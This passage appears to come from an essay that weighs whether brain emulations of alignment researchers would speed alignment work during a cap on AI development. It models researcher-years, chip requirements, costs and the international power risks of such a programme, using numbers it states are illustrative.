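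Suppose each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of missing a fatal flaw in an alignment proposal. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would all miss it 0.8 percent of the time, while three copies of one person with the same blind spot would all miss it close to 20 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real experts who trained together would fall somewhere in between. For a proposal that humanity may get to try only once, the difference could matter more than any gain in speed.

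Operators could run fifteen different people instead of fifteen copies of one person, on the same number of chips. The extra cost would be in scanning, and much of the equipment could be reused, but each scan kills a volunteer. A mixed team would also cooperate less easily than identical copies. Since emulations are most needed for work that nobody can test, the mixed team still looks like the better choice.

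### Solving alignment before the cap fails

Suppose that alignment needs a certain number of further researcher-years, that the cap lasts ten years, and that emulations are ready on its first day. A field of 600 people would supply 6,000 researcher-years, and Binder's emulations would add 450. The emulations would decide the outcome only if alignment needed between 6,000 and 6,450. Below that range, the living researchers would finish without them, and above it, the work would still be incomplete when the cap failed.

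Nobody knows how much work alignment needs. For illustration, suppose it needs between 100 and a million researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely.

| Emulations, all ready on the first day | Emulation-years in ten years | Chance that they make the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's 9, at five times real time | 450 | 0.8 percent |
| 10 percent of today's stock, in real time | 1,500 | 2.4 percent |
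| All of today's stock, in real time | 15,000 | 14 percent |

These chances don't account for duplicated effort or growth in the field of living researchers, which would both lower them, or for differences in ability and speed, which could raise them a great deal. They also depend on the assumption that ordinary researchers could succeed given enough time, which Yudkowsky doubts.

In an essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow". That could be an argument for emulations, but he proposes making AI systems safe enough to do the research. He adds that the amount of time still matters even if AIs do most of the work, so on his view a halt would be useful with or without emulations.

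### A lasting advantage for one holder

In Shulman's scenario, a project runs many millions of copies. All of today's chips could run about 1,500 of Binder's emulations, roughly the staff of a small university. A government with a tenth of the chips could run about 150. A group that size could make an important discovery, but it could not outperform a rival country's scientists and engineers in every field.

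This could change if emulations improved their own software, as in Shulman's model. If they cut the requirement from 20,000 chips per emulation to the 15 implied by Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain, 300,000 chips would run 20,000 emulations. It could also change if the holder used the chips for a banned training run. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could do the 10^24 FLOP of such a run in about 14 hours at their peak rate, counting matrix circuits. An allotment of 300,000 could do it in less than an hour.

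Other governments would know this. In Carlsmith's simple model, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Each country then has a good reason to hold back as long as the other does. If only one of them had emulations, the other might doubt that it was holding back. Carlsmith worries more generally that international restraint tends to concentrate power, especially when the rules allow safety research, and an emulation programme is a clear example. Joint control of the sites would reduce the danger, but it would also give both sides the results.

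### The output that would change the answer

A sceptic's best reply is that the work emulations would do is available elsewhere. AI agents do measurable research for a few dollars an hour, living experts can supervise them for a few hundred, and a halt gives both of them time. A supporter can accept all of that and still want emulations for their judgement. On this view, there are too few people whose judgement others trust on questions that no test can settle, and copying is the only way to get more of one such person's time. This leaves open whether a panel of living experts would do instead, and how anyone would know that the copy had kept the original's judgement.

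The threshold is easier to state when the aim is volume. The next table shows how many emulation-years per calendar year would double the pace of a field of 600 people, if fast emulations count only as extra researchers. The chip figures assume that 20,000 chips run one emulation at twice real time. About 30 million H100-equivalents are running today.

| λ | Emulation-years per calendar year | Chips, if emulations are average researchers | Chips, if each does the work of ten |
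|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 6 million | 600,000 |
| 0.4 | 2,800 | 28 million | 2.8 million |
| 0.2 | 18,600 | 186 million | 19 million |

An allotment of 1 percent, or 300,000 chips, falls short in every row. With 10 percent, emulations could double the pace if each did the work of ten average researchers and λ was 0.4 or higher. Average emulations would need at least a fifth of the world's chips to do the same.

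If speed counts in full, a small team could also match the living field by running faster. Fifteen emulations would need to run at about 2.1 times real time with λ at 0.2, 4.4 times with λ at 0.4, and 40 times if nobody duplicated any work. If half of their work was waiting for experiments, their overall speed-up would always stay below 2, which is too low in all three cases.

Emulations would be cheaper than human experts only if they needed far fewer chips than Binder estimates. At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation running in real time with ordinary working habits would cost the same as a $200-an-hour expert if it needed about 23 chips. A rested copy that worked every hour it ran could use 100 chips at the same cost. If a halt left so many chips idle that rents fell to a tenth, these limits would rise to about 230 and 1,000 chips, still at least 20 times below his central estimate.
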